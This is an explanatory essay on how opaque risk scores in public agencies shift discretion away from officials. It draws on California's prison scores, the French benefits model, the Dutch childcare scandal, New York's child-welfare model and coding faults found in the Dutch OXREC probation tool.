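# Opaque risk scores and the loss of control in public agencies

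## How a central risk score reaches an official's desk

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person or case is to have a stated outcome, such as a new offence or a benefit overpayment. Public agencies use such scores in prisons, parole, child protection and welfare. The official who handles the case (the local user) rarely helps make the score. Typically, a vendor (an outside company, university or non-profit) designs the model that calculates it. A ministry or national agency adopts the model for all its offices. An integrator, which may be a contractor or the agency's own IT unit, builds it into the software that officials use. The local user sees the score on a screen and must make a decision about a person.

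Official counts of these systems are recent and not very stable. A 2023 law requires California's technology department to list every "high-risk" system that state agencies use to assist or replace discretionary decisions with serious effects on people, including systems that produce only a score. The first list, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), records answers from 198 of 204 agencies, none of which reported such a system. The second, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), includes six systems in use at three agencies and one in development at a fourth. Three of the six serve prisons and parole, one sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk, and two check students' exams and essays for cheating.

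California's technology department attributes the higher count of six high-risk systems to closer questioning of the agencies, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The corrections department had already used one of the six, COMPAS, for at least a decade. Six is probably still too low for the public sector as a whole, because the law does not cover the courts, the University of California or county governments. In France, CAF, the network of family benefits offices, has used a new version of its national scoring model since January 2026.

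### Why agencies want scores

Before risk scores, officials relied on rules and their own judgement. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called them "street-level bureaucrats". They include police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. Lipsky argued that these officials' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", in a passage quoted in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002). Legislators cannot foresee every case, so these officials fill the gaps. But in *Street-level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky also described a contradiction in the work, which is that officials are supposed to respond to each person individually but have far too many people to do so.

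Such discretion could be quite arbitrary. Bovens and Zouridis describe the Dutch student grants office of the mid-twentieth century, where officials knew many applicants personally and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. At times, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Two students in the same position could receive different grants without knowing why.

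A good argument for scores, and one that critics should address, is that a model applies the same weights to everyone. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is sceptical of how governments use these tools, but he cites research by Kleinberg and colleagues suggesting that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. He also lists tools in criminal justice, education, policing and welfare with notably high error rates. An agency can therefore learn little about the particular model it is about to buy from a study in which a well-built model beats unaided judgement.

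For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha spent two years observing a child welfare agency. They describe a sector with little money, heavy caseloads and high staff turnover, where algorithms appeal to agencies as a way to "do more with less". Some grants favour agencies that invest in such systems. The press attacks agencies both when they remove children from their parents and when they fail to remove a child who later comes to harm, so a tool that helps with the decision is attractive. Saxena and Guha cite a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, which found that 26 US states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it.

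California's corrections department gives similar reasons in the 2026 inventory: less reliance on "gut feelings", more consistency, and faster scoring than staff could manage by hand. The department was answering a question about benefits, and it gave no measurements of time or accuracy with its answers.

### The stages of a score

This section follows the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) because the state describes most of the score's path to an official's desk. The score is "static" because it uses facts a prisoner cannot change, such as age and criminal history. The section uses the French model to fill in the statistical steps.

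Somebody first has to choose the target outcome, which is a policy choice even if a statistician writes it down. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who developed the CSRA and so count as its vendor, built it to predict a felony arrest within three years of release to parole. Arrests are easy to count, but they also depend on the police, so the score reflects both how people behave and where the police look. The French model looks for files with an overpayment of at least 600 euros that lasts at least six months, according to the ethics committee minutes that CAF published.

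The designers then need past cases with known outcomes as training data. The French designers used two samples of checked files, from 2022 and 2023, that were representative of all recipients. If they had used only files that inspectors had picked out as suspicious, the model would have reproduced the inspectors' suspicions.

The designers use these data to estimate weights, which set how much each factor counts. The French team tried 17 factors at that stage. Later minutes from CAF give an example of such a factor. A household that reported a downward discrepancy of 150 euros in at least two quarterly income declarations was 2.9 times as likely to fall within the target.

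To act on a probability, an agency needs thresholds, the cut-offs at which a score changes category or sets off an action. The CSRA has five levels, from 1 (low) to 5 (high risk of violence). The vendor can propose the boundaries between levels, but the corrections department decides what follows from them. The department excludes prisoners at level 5 from its community reentry programmes and puts them under "High Control" supervision on parole.

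The next step is installation. An automated program calculates the CSRA from the state Department of Justice's record of arrests and prosecutions. Before an update, the corrections department and the university each run the algorithm separately as a check. The integrator also connects the score to other software. One tool combines the CSRA with the severity of a parole violation to recommend a sanction, and another calculation uses the CSRA to recommend whether a parolee should be discharged. In France, the plan was to run two models side by side from January 2026 to March 2027 and calculate each monthly score from both, gradually giving the newer model more weight. A household's score could therefore change during those months even if nothing in the household had changed.

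Officials see the score on a screen but little of how it was produced. The corrections department trains the staff who use the CSRA "on where to retrieve the score", and only selected employees learn to calculate one by hand.

In the last stage, the local user makes the decision. A parole agent chooses a sanction. In France an inspector chooses which files to check, and CAF describes the model as decision support for that choice, alongside other routes such as inconsistencies in a file. How much the inspector really decides is an open question even within CAF. In CAF minutes, a working group of the ethics committee warned that if the score determines the outcome, the decision may count as automated even though a person took part. Because so many people contribute, it is also hard to hold any one of them responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands.

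### A worked example

The French model is a logistic regression, a standard method for turning a list of factors into a probability. The general formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …))

Here p is the probability of the target outcome and b0 is a constant that sets the starting level. Each x is a factor that equals 1 if it applies to the person and 0 if it does not, and the b in front of it is its weight. Some models also use factors that take other values, such as age. The formula adds up the weights that apply and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

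In an invented probation model, b0 is −2.0, an earlier conviction has a weight of 0.6, and having no fixed address has a weight of 0.9. For a man with both factors, the total is −2.0 + 0.6 + 0.9 = −0.5, and p is about 38%. The agency calls 30% or more "medium" and anything lower "low", so he is a medium risk.

If someone copying the model into the agency's software types 0.4 instead of 0.9, the total falls to −1.0 and p falls to about 27%.

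| Factors that apply | p with the correct weight (0.9) | p with the wrong weight (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12% | 12% |
| Earlier conviction only | 20% | 20% |
| No fixed address only | 25% | 17% |
| Both | 38% (medium) | 27% (low) |

The man is now rated low risk. His probation officer sees "low" instead of "medium", which doesn't look unusual. The software shows no warning because it calculated correctly from the number it was given. Everyone with a fixed address still gets the right score, so a spot check that included only their files would find nothing. If the score used only two factors, a supervisor might eventually notice that nobody was rated medium risk any more, but with 17, other combinations would still produce medium ratings.

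The size of the slip is easier to understand in terms of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A weight of 0.9 multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 2.5, and a weight of 0.4 multiplies them by about 1.5.

### Where the discretion went

People other than the probation officer chose the 0.9 and the 30%. Bovens and Zouridis described this shift in who decides before risk scores were common. They distinguish three types of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide cases and computers at most store the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the computer largely determines how cases are handled, and officials have little discretion left. In a system-level bureaucracy, officials do not handle routine cases.

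The Dutch student grants office passed through all three stages. It began to mechanise in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s the officials formally responsible for each grant were in practice pressing a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff mostly typed in forms, and from the mid-1990s applicants increasingly entered the data themselves. The handling of speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, cameras recorded the offence and a central agency sent out a fixed fine, which the law did not allow to be reduced for a missing sign.

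Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into code and must settle what its vague terms mean. The designers of the student finance system, for example, translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Such choices resemble those of Lipsky's officials, except that each one applies to every case. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) adds that an official could soften a rule for one person, whereas softening an encoded rule means redesigning the system.

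Bovens and Zouridis confined this account to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed law, and left open whether it would also apply to policing or teaching. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, review a long dispute over whether technology limits or supports officials' discretion. They conclude that it redistributes discretion across levels of an institution, with the effect depending on the task. Most agencies that use risk scores seem to be at the screen level, where a person still signs the decision. But a score goes further than the Dutch systems did in one respect, because no statute contains the 0.9, whereas a citizen with some patience could look up in a statute the rules that those systems encoded.

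### What effective control requires

An official can sign a decision without controlling it. To have effective control over a risk score, the official must understand it well enough to doubt it, be able to depart from it, and be able to get it corrected.

An official can understand a score without knowing the mathematics. The probation officer in the example would need to know that the missing address counted, and roughly how heavily, to notice that "low" looked odd. Officials may lack this knowledge because of secrecy, complexity or lack of training. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that campaigns against the benefits score, quotes a local CAF director who defended an earlier version as neutral because "no one can explain why a file is targeted". If that was true, nobody in his office could question a score on its merits. The fund has since published the source code of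 the new model, which helps outside experts more than an inspector with many files to check.

A decision to depart from a score is called an override. California's prison counsellors can adjust a COMPAS risk level that does not fit the person, for instance because a very old crime has pushed it up. Parole agents can choose a sanction other than the recommended one if they identify "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" factors.

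Correcting a score is harder. The corrections department states that it "cannot change automated CSRA scores", and a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported his criminal history. The county can presumably fix an error in the record, but it has no control over the weights used to calculate the score. A parole agent who rejects a recommended sanction does not change the CSRA score behind it, and the same score is used in the calculation again when the parolee is considered for discharge.

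## Why officials cannot see how a score was reached

An official who suspects that a score is wrong needs to find out what went into it, but usually cannot. This is often called the "black box" problem, a phrase that covers several different problems. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state keeps the model to itself. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or statistics even when given access to them. The third is complexity, where even a specialist with full access cannot follow how the model gets from the facts to the result. Officials also face a fourth cause, which is that their software shows the score but not the factors behind it.

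Fixing one of these causes often leaves the others in place. For example, a vendor can publish all its code without changing what caseworkers see on their screens.

### Secrecy and the contract

A short list of weights is easy to copy, so a vendor that hopes to sell the same model to many agencies has a reason to keep it secret. Agencies usually accept this secrecy when they sign the contract. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), a study for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, covers 621 state contracts for AI systems, found through records requests in 27 states and searches of contract databases in all 50. Its definition of AI includes simple eligibility rules and its sample is not random, so it is better evidence of what such contracts contain than of how common any one clause is.

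According to Fergusson, most vendors claim that the logic of their systems is proprietary, so agencies depend on them to run systems that the agencies do not understand. When EPIC asked the Illinois Department of Employment Security for records on a fraud detection system from Pondera, a Thomson Reuters company, the department withheld several documents as "proprietary and confidential". Illinois also has a contract with Thomson Reuters that gives the state "sole and exclusive ownership" of all work the vendor performs under it, which appears to include predictions about people. That clause probably does not cover a model the vendor had already built, so the state could own the scores without knowing how they are calculated.

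Some agencies never receive a model. The housing authority in Washington, D.C., pays a company called RentGrow to check prospective tenants. A national criminal screening costs 18 dollars, and a rental payment history costs one dollar. Because RentGrow sells these checks as a service, the authority has no direct access to the automated process that produces the reports. Fergusson points out that if the reports were biased, the authority would have no easy way to investigate.

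Service contracts also make updates harder to check. A vendor that runs the model on its own computers can change a weight at any time, and unless the contract requires notice and a new test, the agency may not learn of the change until scores visibly shift. California's corrections department avoids this problem with the CSRA by running the algorithm itself.

Many contracts include a right to audit, but the audit may not cover how the system makes decisions. Michigan's contract for MiDAS, an automated unemployment system that the company Fast Enterprises built in 2013, let the state inspect the vendor's data privacy and information security, including on site. Such an inspection would be unlikely to reveal wrong fraud findings, of which MiDAS produced more than 40,000. Michigan's later contract with Deloitte is stronger. Deloitte has to deposit its source code and documentation with an escrow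 agent, a third party that holds them for safekeeping, and the state can pay that agent to check that the deposit is complete and matches the software. That check does not test whether the system's decisions are right, and the official who handles the claim still sees no more than before.

An agency might not negotiate its own audit and disclosure terms. Under cooperative purchasing, one "lead state" negotiates a master agreement and other states buy from it. Fergusson found that procurement officials in at least 42 states had joined such agreements, which could send more than $184 million to dozens of AI vendors. Actual spending is probably lower, because EPIC's price estimates assume that every state buys everything on offer. Buying this way is quicker and often cheaper, but a welfare department that does so accepts audit and disclosure terms that someone in another state agreed to for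 a general catalogue of IT products.

In theory, open-records laws offer a way around the contract. Bunnell, in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* (2021), describes them as weak in practice because US courts persistently protect trade secrets, even when the secret is a model that a public agency uses on citizens. Bunnell proposes giving a state or city commission the power to inspect such models while keeping the vendor's information confidential. This might satisfy both sides, but it would not help the officials who use the scores, because the commission's file would be closed to them.

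A better argument for secrecy than the vendor's profits is that claimants who knew exactly what triggers a fraud check could avoid it. This argument is weak for a score like the CSRA, which uses facts nobody can change, and stronger for a benefits score that depends on how people fill in forms. Even then, it only justifies keeping the factors from claimants. An inspector could leak them, but agencies already trust inspectors with people's income records.

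### Nobody to read the model

Even if a vendor hands everything over, someone at the agency must be able to understand it. State agencies struggle to recruit people with that expertise, which Fergusson gives as one of the main reasons they turn to vendors. The people best able to explain a model therefore often work for the company that sold it. Many agencies also keep no record of what problem a system was supposed to solve or how to measure its success, so even a new employee with the right skills would have little to test it against.

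Publishing the code, as the French benefits fund has done, does not enable officials to see how a score was reached. Training and contracts that leave the agency in charge of the system would help. Fergusson cites Arizona's contract with Accenture for a public benefits platform that runs in the state's own cloud account. Accenture must keep a training version of the platform up to date and help the state run its training sessions.

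Most staff do not have to read the model themselves, but the agency must employ at least one person who can answer their questions when a score looks odd.

### Complexity

Even that specialist could not work out how some models reach a score. In a logistic regression like the invented probation model, each factor adds a fixed amount to the total, so an official could see what each one contributed. In many machine learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Having no fixed address might raise the predicted risk for a man of 22, lower it slightly for a man of 50 and make no difference to anyone with a job. With 20 yes-or-no factors, there are 190 pairs that could interact in this way and just over a million possible combinations of answers.

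Neither full access nor training removes this difficulty. The agency can choose a simpler model, or add a second program that estimates which factors mattered most in a particular case, but those estimates can be wrong.

Complexity is probably a smaller part of the problem in public agencies than the term "black box" suggests. Neither the French benefits score nor the CSRA has that kind of complexity, yet most staff who use the CSRA see only the result.

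### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The best-known example of a risk score given without reasons comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch government reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the correct amount later, so an error can leave a family in debt. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the tax authorities' use of nationality data. It published its report in July 2020. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) relies on that investigation for most of its account of how the risk-scoring model worked, so the two reports are not independent evidence of the model's design.

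In 2013, the tax authorities adopted what they called a risk classification model, which estimated the risk that an application or renewal was inaccurate. The designers built it by comparing correct and incorrect past applications, and they used several dozen risk factors. An application received one or more points for each factor it met, depending on the factor's weight, and the total was the risk score. The model also had a self-learning element, so it could change with experience without a programmer changing it.

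Applications with low scores went through automatically. Those with the highest scores went to a civil servant for manual review, and the family's payments stopped immediately. The civil servant, who had the power to label the applicant a fraudster, knew that the score was high but received no information about why.

Reviewers asked parents for more evidence, but parents who wanted to know what was wrong or missing often got no answer. Amnesty International attributes this to the tax authorities' consistent refusal to explain their decisions. Even a helpful official could not have told a family why the model had selected them.

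One factor reviewers could not see was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without it received higher scores. The Dutch government replied to Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty answered that scoring people partly on whether they are Dutch is scoring them by nationality, even if the model treats all foreigners alike. Amnesty is surely right, and the government's reply is hard to reconcile with what it told parliament. In a letter of December 2021, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, recalled endorsing the data protection authority's conclusions when the report came out. The authority then imposed a fine of 2.75 million euros for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality, as the Dutch technology magazine Computable reported. Among other things, the tax authorities should have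 erased data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities by January 2014, because these had no bearing on an application.

Showing the reasons would not have been technically difficult. The score was a sum of points, so the screen could have listed the factors behind it, including citizenship. Some reviewers would presumably have objected, but the list would not have helped with reviewers who saw nothing wrong with using citizenship. There may have been some, because tax officials themselves searched their databases by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it.

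Amnesty International calls the Dutch model a black box, meaning that its own users cannot see how it works. It wants the government to stop using black boxes in high-risk areas and to ban self-learning algorithms from decisions with a major impact on people. A ban on self-learning would make the model easier for specialists to follow, but a fixed table of points can be just as invisible to a reviewer. The ban on black boxes would do more, provided it covers every system that fits Amnesty's description.

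The model was only one cause of the scandal, and Amnesty International does not claim otherwise. Tens of thousands of families also suffered under harsh rules, and could lose all the benefits they had received over a missing signature. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their new detection methods, which gave them a reason not to check too closely whether accusations were correct. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

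### New York City's in-house model

New York City's child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), built its risk model in its own Office of Research Analytics, so no vendor is responsible for any opacity in the scores. The model estimates the chance that a child will suffer severe injury at home, and ACS began using it in 2018. *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes the model using documents that include an internal technical audit, which The Markup obtained through a public records request.

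The model uses 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number of siblings, caretakers' mental health, and the number and length of calls to the agency about a child. ACS opens tens of thousands of investigations a year but can give an extra review to only 200 or 300 cases a month, which it chooses using the score. A senior specialist may then call the investigators to an "action meeting" and direct them to take further steps, such as interviewing relatives or consulting the agency's family court lawyers.

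The Markup reports that ACS does not tell caseworkers, families or families' lawyers when the algorithm flags a case. EFF, a digital rights group commenting on these findings, adds that caseworkers do not know why a case is flagged. That seems to follow, although EFF offered no separate evidence. A caseworker may therefore receive new instructions about a family from a senior colleague without knowing that a score prompted them. A caseworker who knew that the length of phone calls counted toward the score could ask whether a vindictive former partner had just talked for a long time.

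Caseworkers also do not know how often the model's flags are wrong, and knowing this would change how they treat a flag. Severe harm is so rare that the model's predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", according to the internal audit. Suppose ACS reviewed 3,000 flagged cases in a year, and 50 of them would otherwise have ended in severe harm. About 98% of the flags would be false alarms, even if the model had missed no cases of severe harm. Such a model can still be worth using. The auditors concluded that the ACS model identified past cases of harm more accurately than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old.

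Withholding a family's score from caseworkers in New York keeps them from deferring to it, which is a reasonable argument for the practice. But the score still influences the case because it brings in the specialist, and the caseworker, who is the person most likely to notice that the score is wrong about the family, cannot check it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which also scores families, made a similar argument for withholding when a judge asked to see a family's score. According to EFF, the county resisted because it did not want to influence the legal proceedings.

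Defector reports that ACS considers public oversight of its models unnecessary because they only rank cases for staff to review. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that staff decide on interventions. But ACS has not studied how the extra review affects a case, including whether the child ends up in foster care.

Building the model in-house avoided vendor trade secrets and reliance on somebody else's computers, but ACS still refused a request for the algorithm under New York's public records law, on the ground that disclosure could endanger someone's life or safety. Even the years of the cases behind the model are uncertain. The Markup gives 2013 and 2014, whereas Just Tech describes two ACS models, built with help from consultants at two New York universities, and gives 2009 to 2017. The accounts may refer to different versions, but outsiders cannot easily check.

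### Would a simple model be enough?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that agencies should not use models that need a second program to explain them. She reasoned that the explanation will sometimes mislead unless it always matches the model, in which case the agency could use the explanation instead. When the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and past convictions, a simple model often predicts about as well as a complex one. Rudin disputed the common belief that simple models are less accurate, citing a short list of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS.

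Most public risk scores use data of this kind, so an agency should have to show that a complex model predicts better before it buys one. Often the complex model will not predict better. But the Dutch points system was already fairly simple, and its reviewers still could not see how it produced a score. OXREC, a tool for estimating reoffending risk, was also fairly simple, but the Dutch probation officers who used it could not see its weights. A simple formula makes it possible to give officials accurate reasons for a score, but someone still has to put those reasons on the screen, and the vendor has to allow it.

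Officials may not catch more errors even when they can see how a score was calculated. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its prediction. Seeing a simple model's weights helped people work out what it would predict. However, seeing the weights also made participants worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, possibly because they had too much information to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

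Some results are more encouraging. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced blind reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze alone. None of these experiments involved public officials with real cases, and an experienced caseworker knows far more about a family than an online study participant knows about a stranger's apartment. But the experiments do suggest that an explanation is most useful when the reader can check it quickly.

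In the invented probation model, the screen could list "earlier conviction" and "no fixed address" beside the man's score. An officer who knows that he moved in with his sister last month would see at once that the second entry is wrong. But the officer would not discover the mistyped weight, because the list would show only that having no fixed address raises the risk, which looks reasonable.

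## How an error in a shared score stays hidden

For about seven years, Dutch probation officers used a risk score that had a wrong weight much like the one in the invented model, as well as a larger fault. The score, OXREC (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool), estimates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend. All three Dutch probation organisations (a general one, one run by the Salvation Army and one for people with addictions) adopted it in 2018, and their staff used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Inspectors found the faults only in 2025, when they read the code. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published the fullest account, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, in February 2026.

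### What OXREC calculates

Probation officers advise prosecutors, judges and the prison service. An officer's report covers the offence, the person's history and circumstances, and the risk of reoffending. It can recommend conditions such as treatment or a ban from a certain place. The judge may consider the advice when choosing a sentence.

The officer first works through a structured questionnaire on nine areas of life, including housing, money, friends and addiction. The officer then answers OXREC's thirteen questions. They cover:

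- sex, age and marital status
- education, employment, income and a score for the neighbourhood
- alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems
- length of detention, whether the offence was violent, and earlier convictions for violence

OXREC converts the answers into the chance of any new offence (general reoffending) and the chance of a new violent offence, each within one year and within two. It then classes the two-year percentages as low, medium or high. According to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a general risk below 30% is low and one of 50% or more is high. For violence, the thresholds are 10% and 30%. Someone with a 36% chance of any new offence and a 7% chance of a violent one is therefore rated medium for general reoffending and low for violence.

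The percentages and categories go into the officer's report automatically, and the prosecutor, the judge and the person concerned all receive the report. The inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mention an OXREC estimate. The courts publish only some of their rulings, so the total is higher.

### Swedish weights, Dutch cases

Researchers at the University of Oxford, the vendor in this case, developed OXREC in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. They used Cox regression, a method that estimates how quickly an event such as a new offence happens. The probation organisations wanted to use the tool on a different group, which included people on probation who had never been in prison and suspects who had not been convicted. Before adopting it, they asked the Oxford team to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012.

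The test measured how well OXREC ranks people, using the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. OXREC had an AUC of 0.75 in the Swedish data and 0.68 in the Dutch data, so in about 68 out of 100 such Dutch pairs, the person who reoffended had the higher score. On the inspectorate's scale, this is a fall from "reasonable" to "limited".

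A model can rank people well and still give the wrong percentages. If it is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% will reoffend. OXREC was poorly calibrated in the Dutch test, where it substantially overestimated the risk. The Dutch group used more drugs and had committed more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners, but reoffended less.

The Oxford team corrected this by multiplying every prediction by a constant, so that the average matched the Dutch figures. This recalibration cannot improve the ranking, because it leaves everyone in the same order. If everyone's risk falls by a quarter, for example, a person at 40% moves to 30% and a person at 20% moves to 15%.

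The tool's weights still come from data on Swedish prisoners from about twenty years ago, although its developers adjusted the overall level of its predictions for the Netherlands. One of the developers, Seena Fazel, disputes that the tool relies on old Swedish data. He told NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that his team had revised and adapted the model for the Netherlands and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal.

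Eleven of the thirteen inputs also have different definitions in Sweden and the Netherlands. In the Swedish data, a person had a job if he earned a wage for at least four hours a month, while Dutch officers also count voluntary work and looking after one's own children. The researchers who ran the Dutch test thought these differences might have contributed to the weaker result.

The Swedish model also had two inputs that the Dutch version leaves out. The probation organisations dropped migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination. Severe mental illness, such as psychosis, was left out because the Dutch test had no data on it. Leaving an input out of a finished model means assuming some value for it. The Dutch version gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one, and it treats everyone as free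 of severe mental illness. Such assumptions are normal when estimating the average risk of a large group. For an individual they are always somewhat wrong, because a person either has a migration background or doesn't, and the officer has no way to enter a psychosis diagnosis in the software.

The inspectorate said the proper remedy was to retrain the model without the two inputs, which would have changed all the other weights too. The probation organisations could have asked for this at the time of the Dutch test, or done it later with the data they had collected since 2018.

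### Three faults in the software

The probation organisations then had to build the formula into their own case management system. The inspectorate compared the result with the published formula and found three faults. The version history and design documents showed that all three had been there since 2018.

The largest fault was that the software swapped OXREC's two formulas, using the one for people who had been in detention on people who had not, and vice versa. As a result, it overestimated the risk for people who had not been detained and underestimated it for people who had.

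The software also classed anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because the two formulas were swapped, these people still got the formula for detainees, which was the correct one for them. The two errors happened to cancel out for this group, so correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

The last fault was in the weight for drug misuse in the prediction of general reoffending. The published weight is 0.571, but the software used 0.512. A Cox model raises e to the power of the weight and multiplies the rate of reoffending by the result, so the software multiplied a drug user's rate by about 1.67 instead of 1.77. For a drug user whose correct risk is 50%, this error alone would lower the predicted risk to roughly 48% and change the category from "high" to "medium".

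### How many people got the wrong category

To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate ran a computer simulation. It calculated each risk twice, once with the published formula and once as the probation organisations had done it, leaving out the same two inputs.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
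| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Risk underestimated | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | over 15 points | about 5 points |

Swapping OXREC's two formulas causes smaller errors for violence than for general reoffending because the formulas differ less for violence. All 97 court rulings that mention OXREC refer to general reoffending.

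Many wrong percentages still led to the right category. The medium category for general reoffending is 20 points wide, so a person scored at 34% instead of the correct 39% is still rated medium. The inspectorate's statement that the tool never gave a correct prediction is accurate but makes the tool sound worse than it was, because some of the errors round to zero.

The 21% is a share of possible combinations of answers, so multiplying it by 43,500 doesn't show that about 9,200 people a year got the wrong category for general reoffending. According to an annex to the report, the inspectors created a dataset of every possible combination, more than 2.9 million in all. The annex describes no weighting for how common each combination is. An elderly married woman with a high income and a two-year prison term for violence apparently counted as much as a single, unemployed man in his twenties with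 a drug problem. The share of actual people who got the wrong category could be higher or lower than 21%.

It is uncertain whether the errors mostly raised or lowered the risk estimates in the real caseload. The question about detention has four possible answers, and three of them are terms of six months or more. The swap lowered the estimated risk for people with such terms. If each answer is equally common, three quarters of the combinations include one of these terms. The simulation found the general risk too low for the same share, although the other faults contributed to that result. Officers use OXREC for every report on a suspect, and many suspects have presumably spent little or no time in detention. If that was true of most of the caseload, the tool may have overestimated general risk more often than it underestimated it, which is the opposite of what the public heard.

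The omitted inputs raise a similar problem. If the combinations included severe mental illness, as the comparison seems to require, half of the simulated people had it. Fazel told NL Times that no more than 3% of people in comparable groups do. In that case, the simulation would exaggerate how often the underestimate happens, although it is still real for a man with psychosis.

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the press release on the report, gives a different figure for the share of recommendations with a wrongly assessed risk, "approximately a quarter". The inspectorate did not explain this figure. It may be 21% rounded up, since the report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*, gives "almost a quarter". Or the inspectorate may have counted everyone with at least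 one wrong category. That share must lie between 21%, if everyone with a wrong violence category also had a wrong general category, and 27%, if none did.

The phrase "of the recommendations" is a mistake. The simulation contained no recommendations, and the inspectors did not examine how much the scores had influenced any. A member of parliament nevertheless asked the government about the "quarter", according to the written parliamentary answers in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026). The state secretary replied with the 21% and the 6%, but also called them shares of "cases".

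Fazel thinks the inspectorate overstated the effect. His team simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%, presumably meaning one percentage point. In his comments to NL Times, he did not say whether he had measured general or violent reoffending. This matters because the inspectorate's averages are also about one point for violence, but five or six times as large for general reoffending.

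Fazel also did not say whether overestimates and underestimates cancel out in his average. They would largely cancel out in the inspectorate's simulation. If 75% of people score 4.9 points too low and 25% score 6.2 points too high, the net error is only about 2 points. The average error can therefore be small even when many people are in the wrong category. Fazel's simulation is the better guide to the average effect if his 100,000 people resembled the real caseload, but no one can check that until he publishes the details.

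The best evidence would come from the real files. In the government's formal response, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary regretted the errors but said that nobody can now establish whether they led to different advice, because an officer's judgement can't be reconstructed afterwards. That is fair about the advice, but the scores could be checked if the probation organisations still have the answers that officers entered, as the suggestion to retrain the model on them implies. The organisations could run those answers through the correct formula and count how many people would have had a different category. This would measure the effect of the swap and the drug weight, but it could not correct for severe mental illness, because officers never entered it.

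### Why probation officers did not notice

Anyone can read OXREC's weights and formulas in a scientific journal, but the officers' software showed only the percentages and categories. Officers therefore could not tell which answers had raised a score, or that one weight differed from the published one.

The same officers also use three scores, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Each answer earns a whole number of points, which the software shows, so an officer with the manual could check a total by hand, which nobody could do from the OXREC screen. Officers also take a course of about six months that covers the tools in detail. The inspectors found no coding faults in these three scores, but this doesn't prove that visible points prevent faults, because simple sums are also easier to program.

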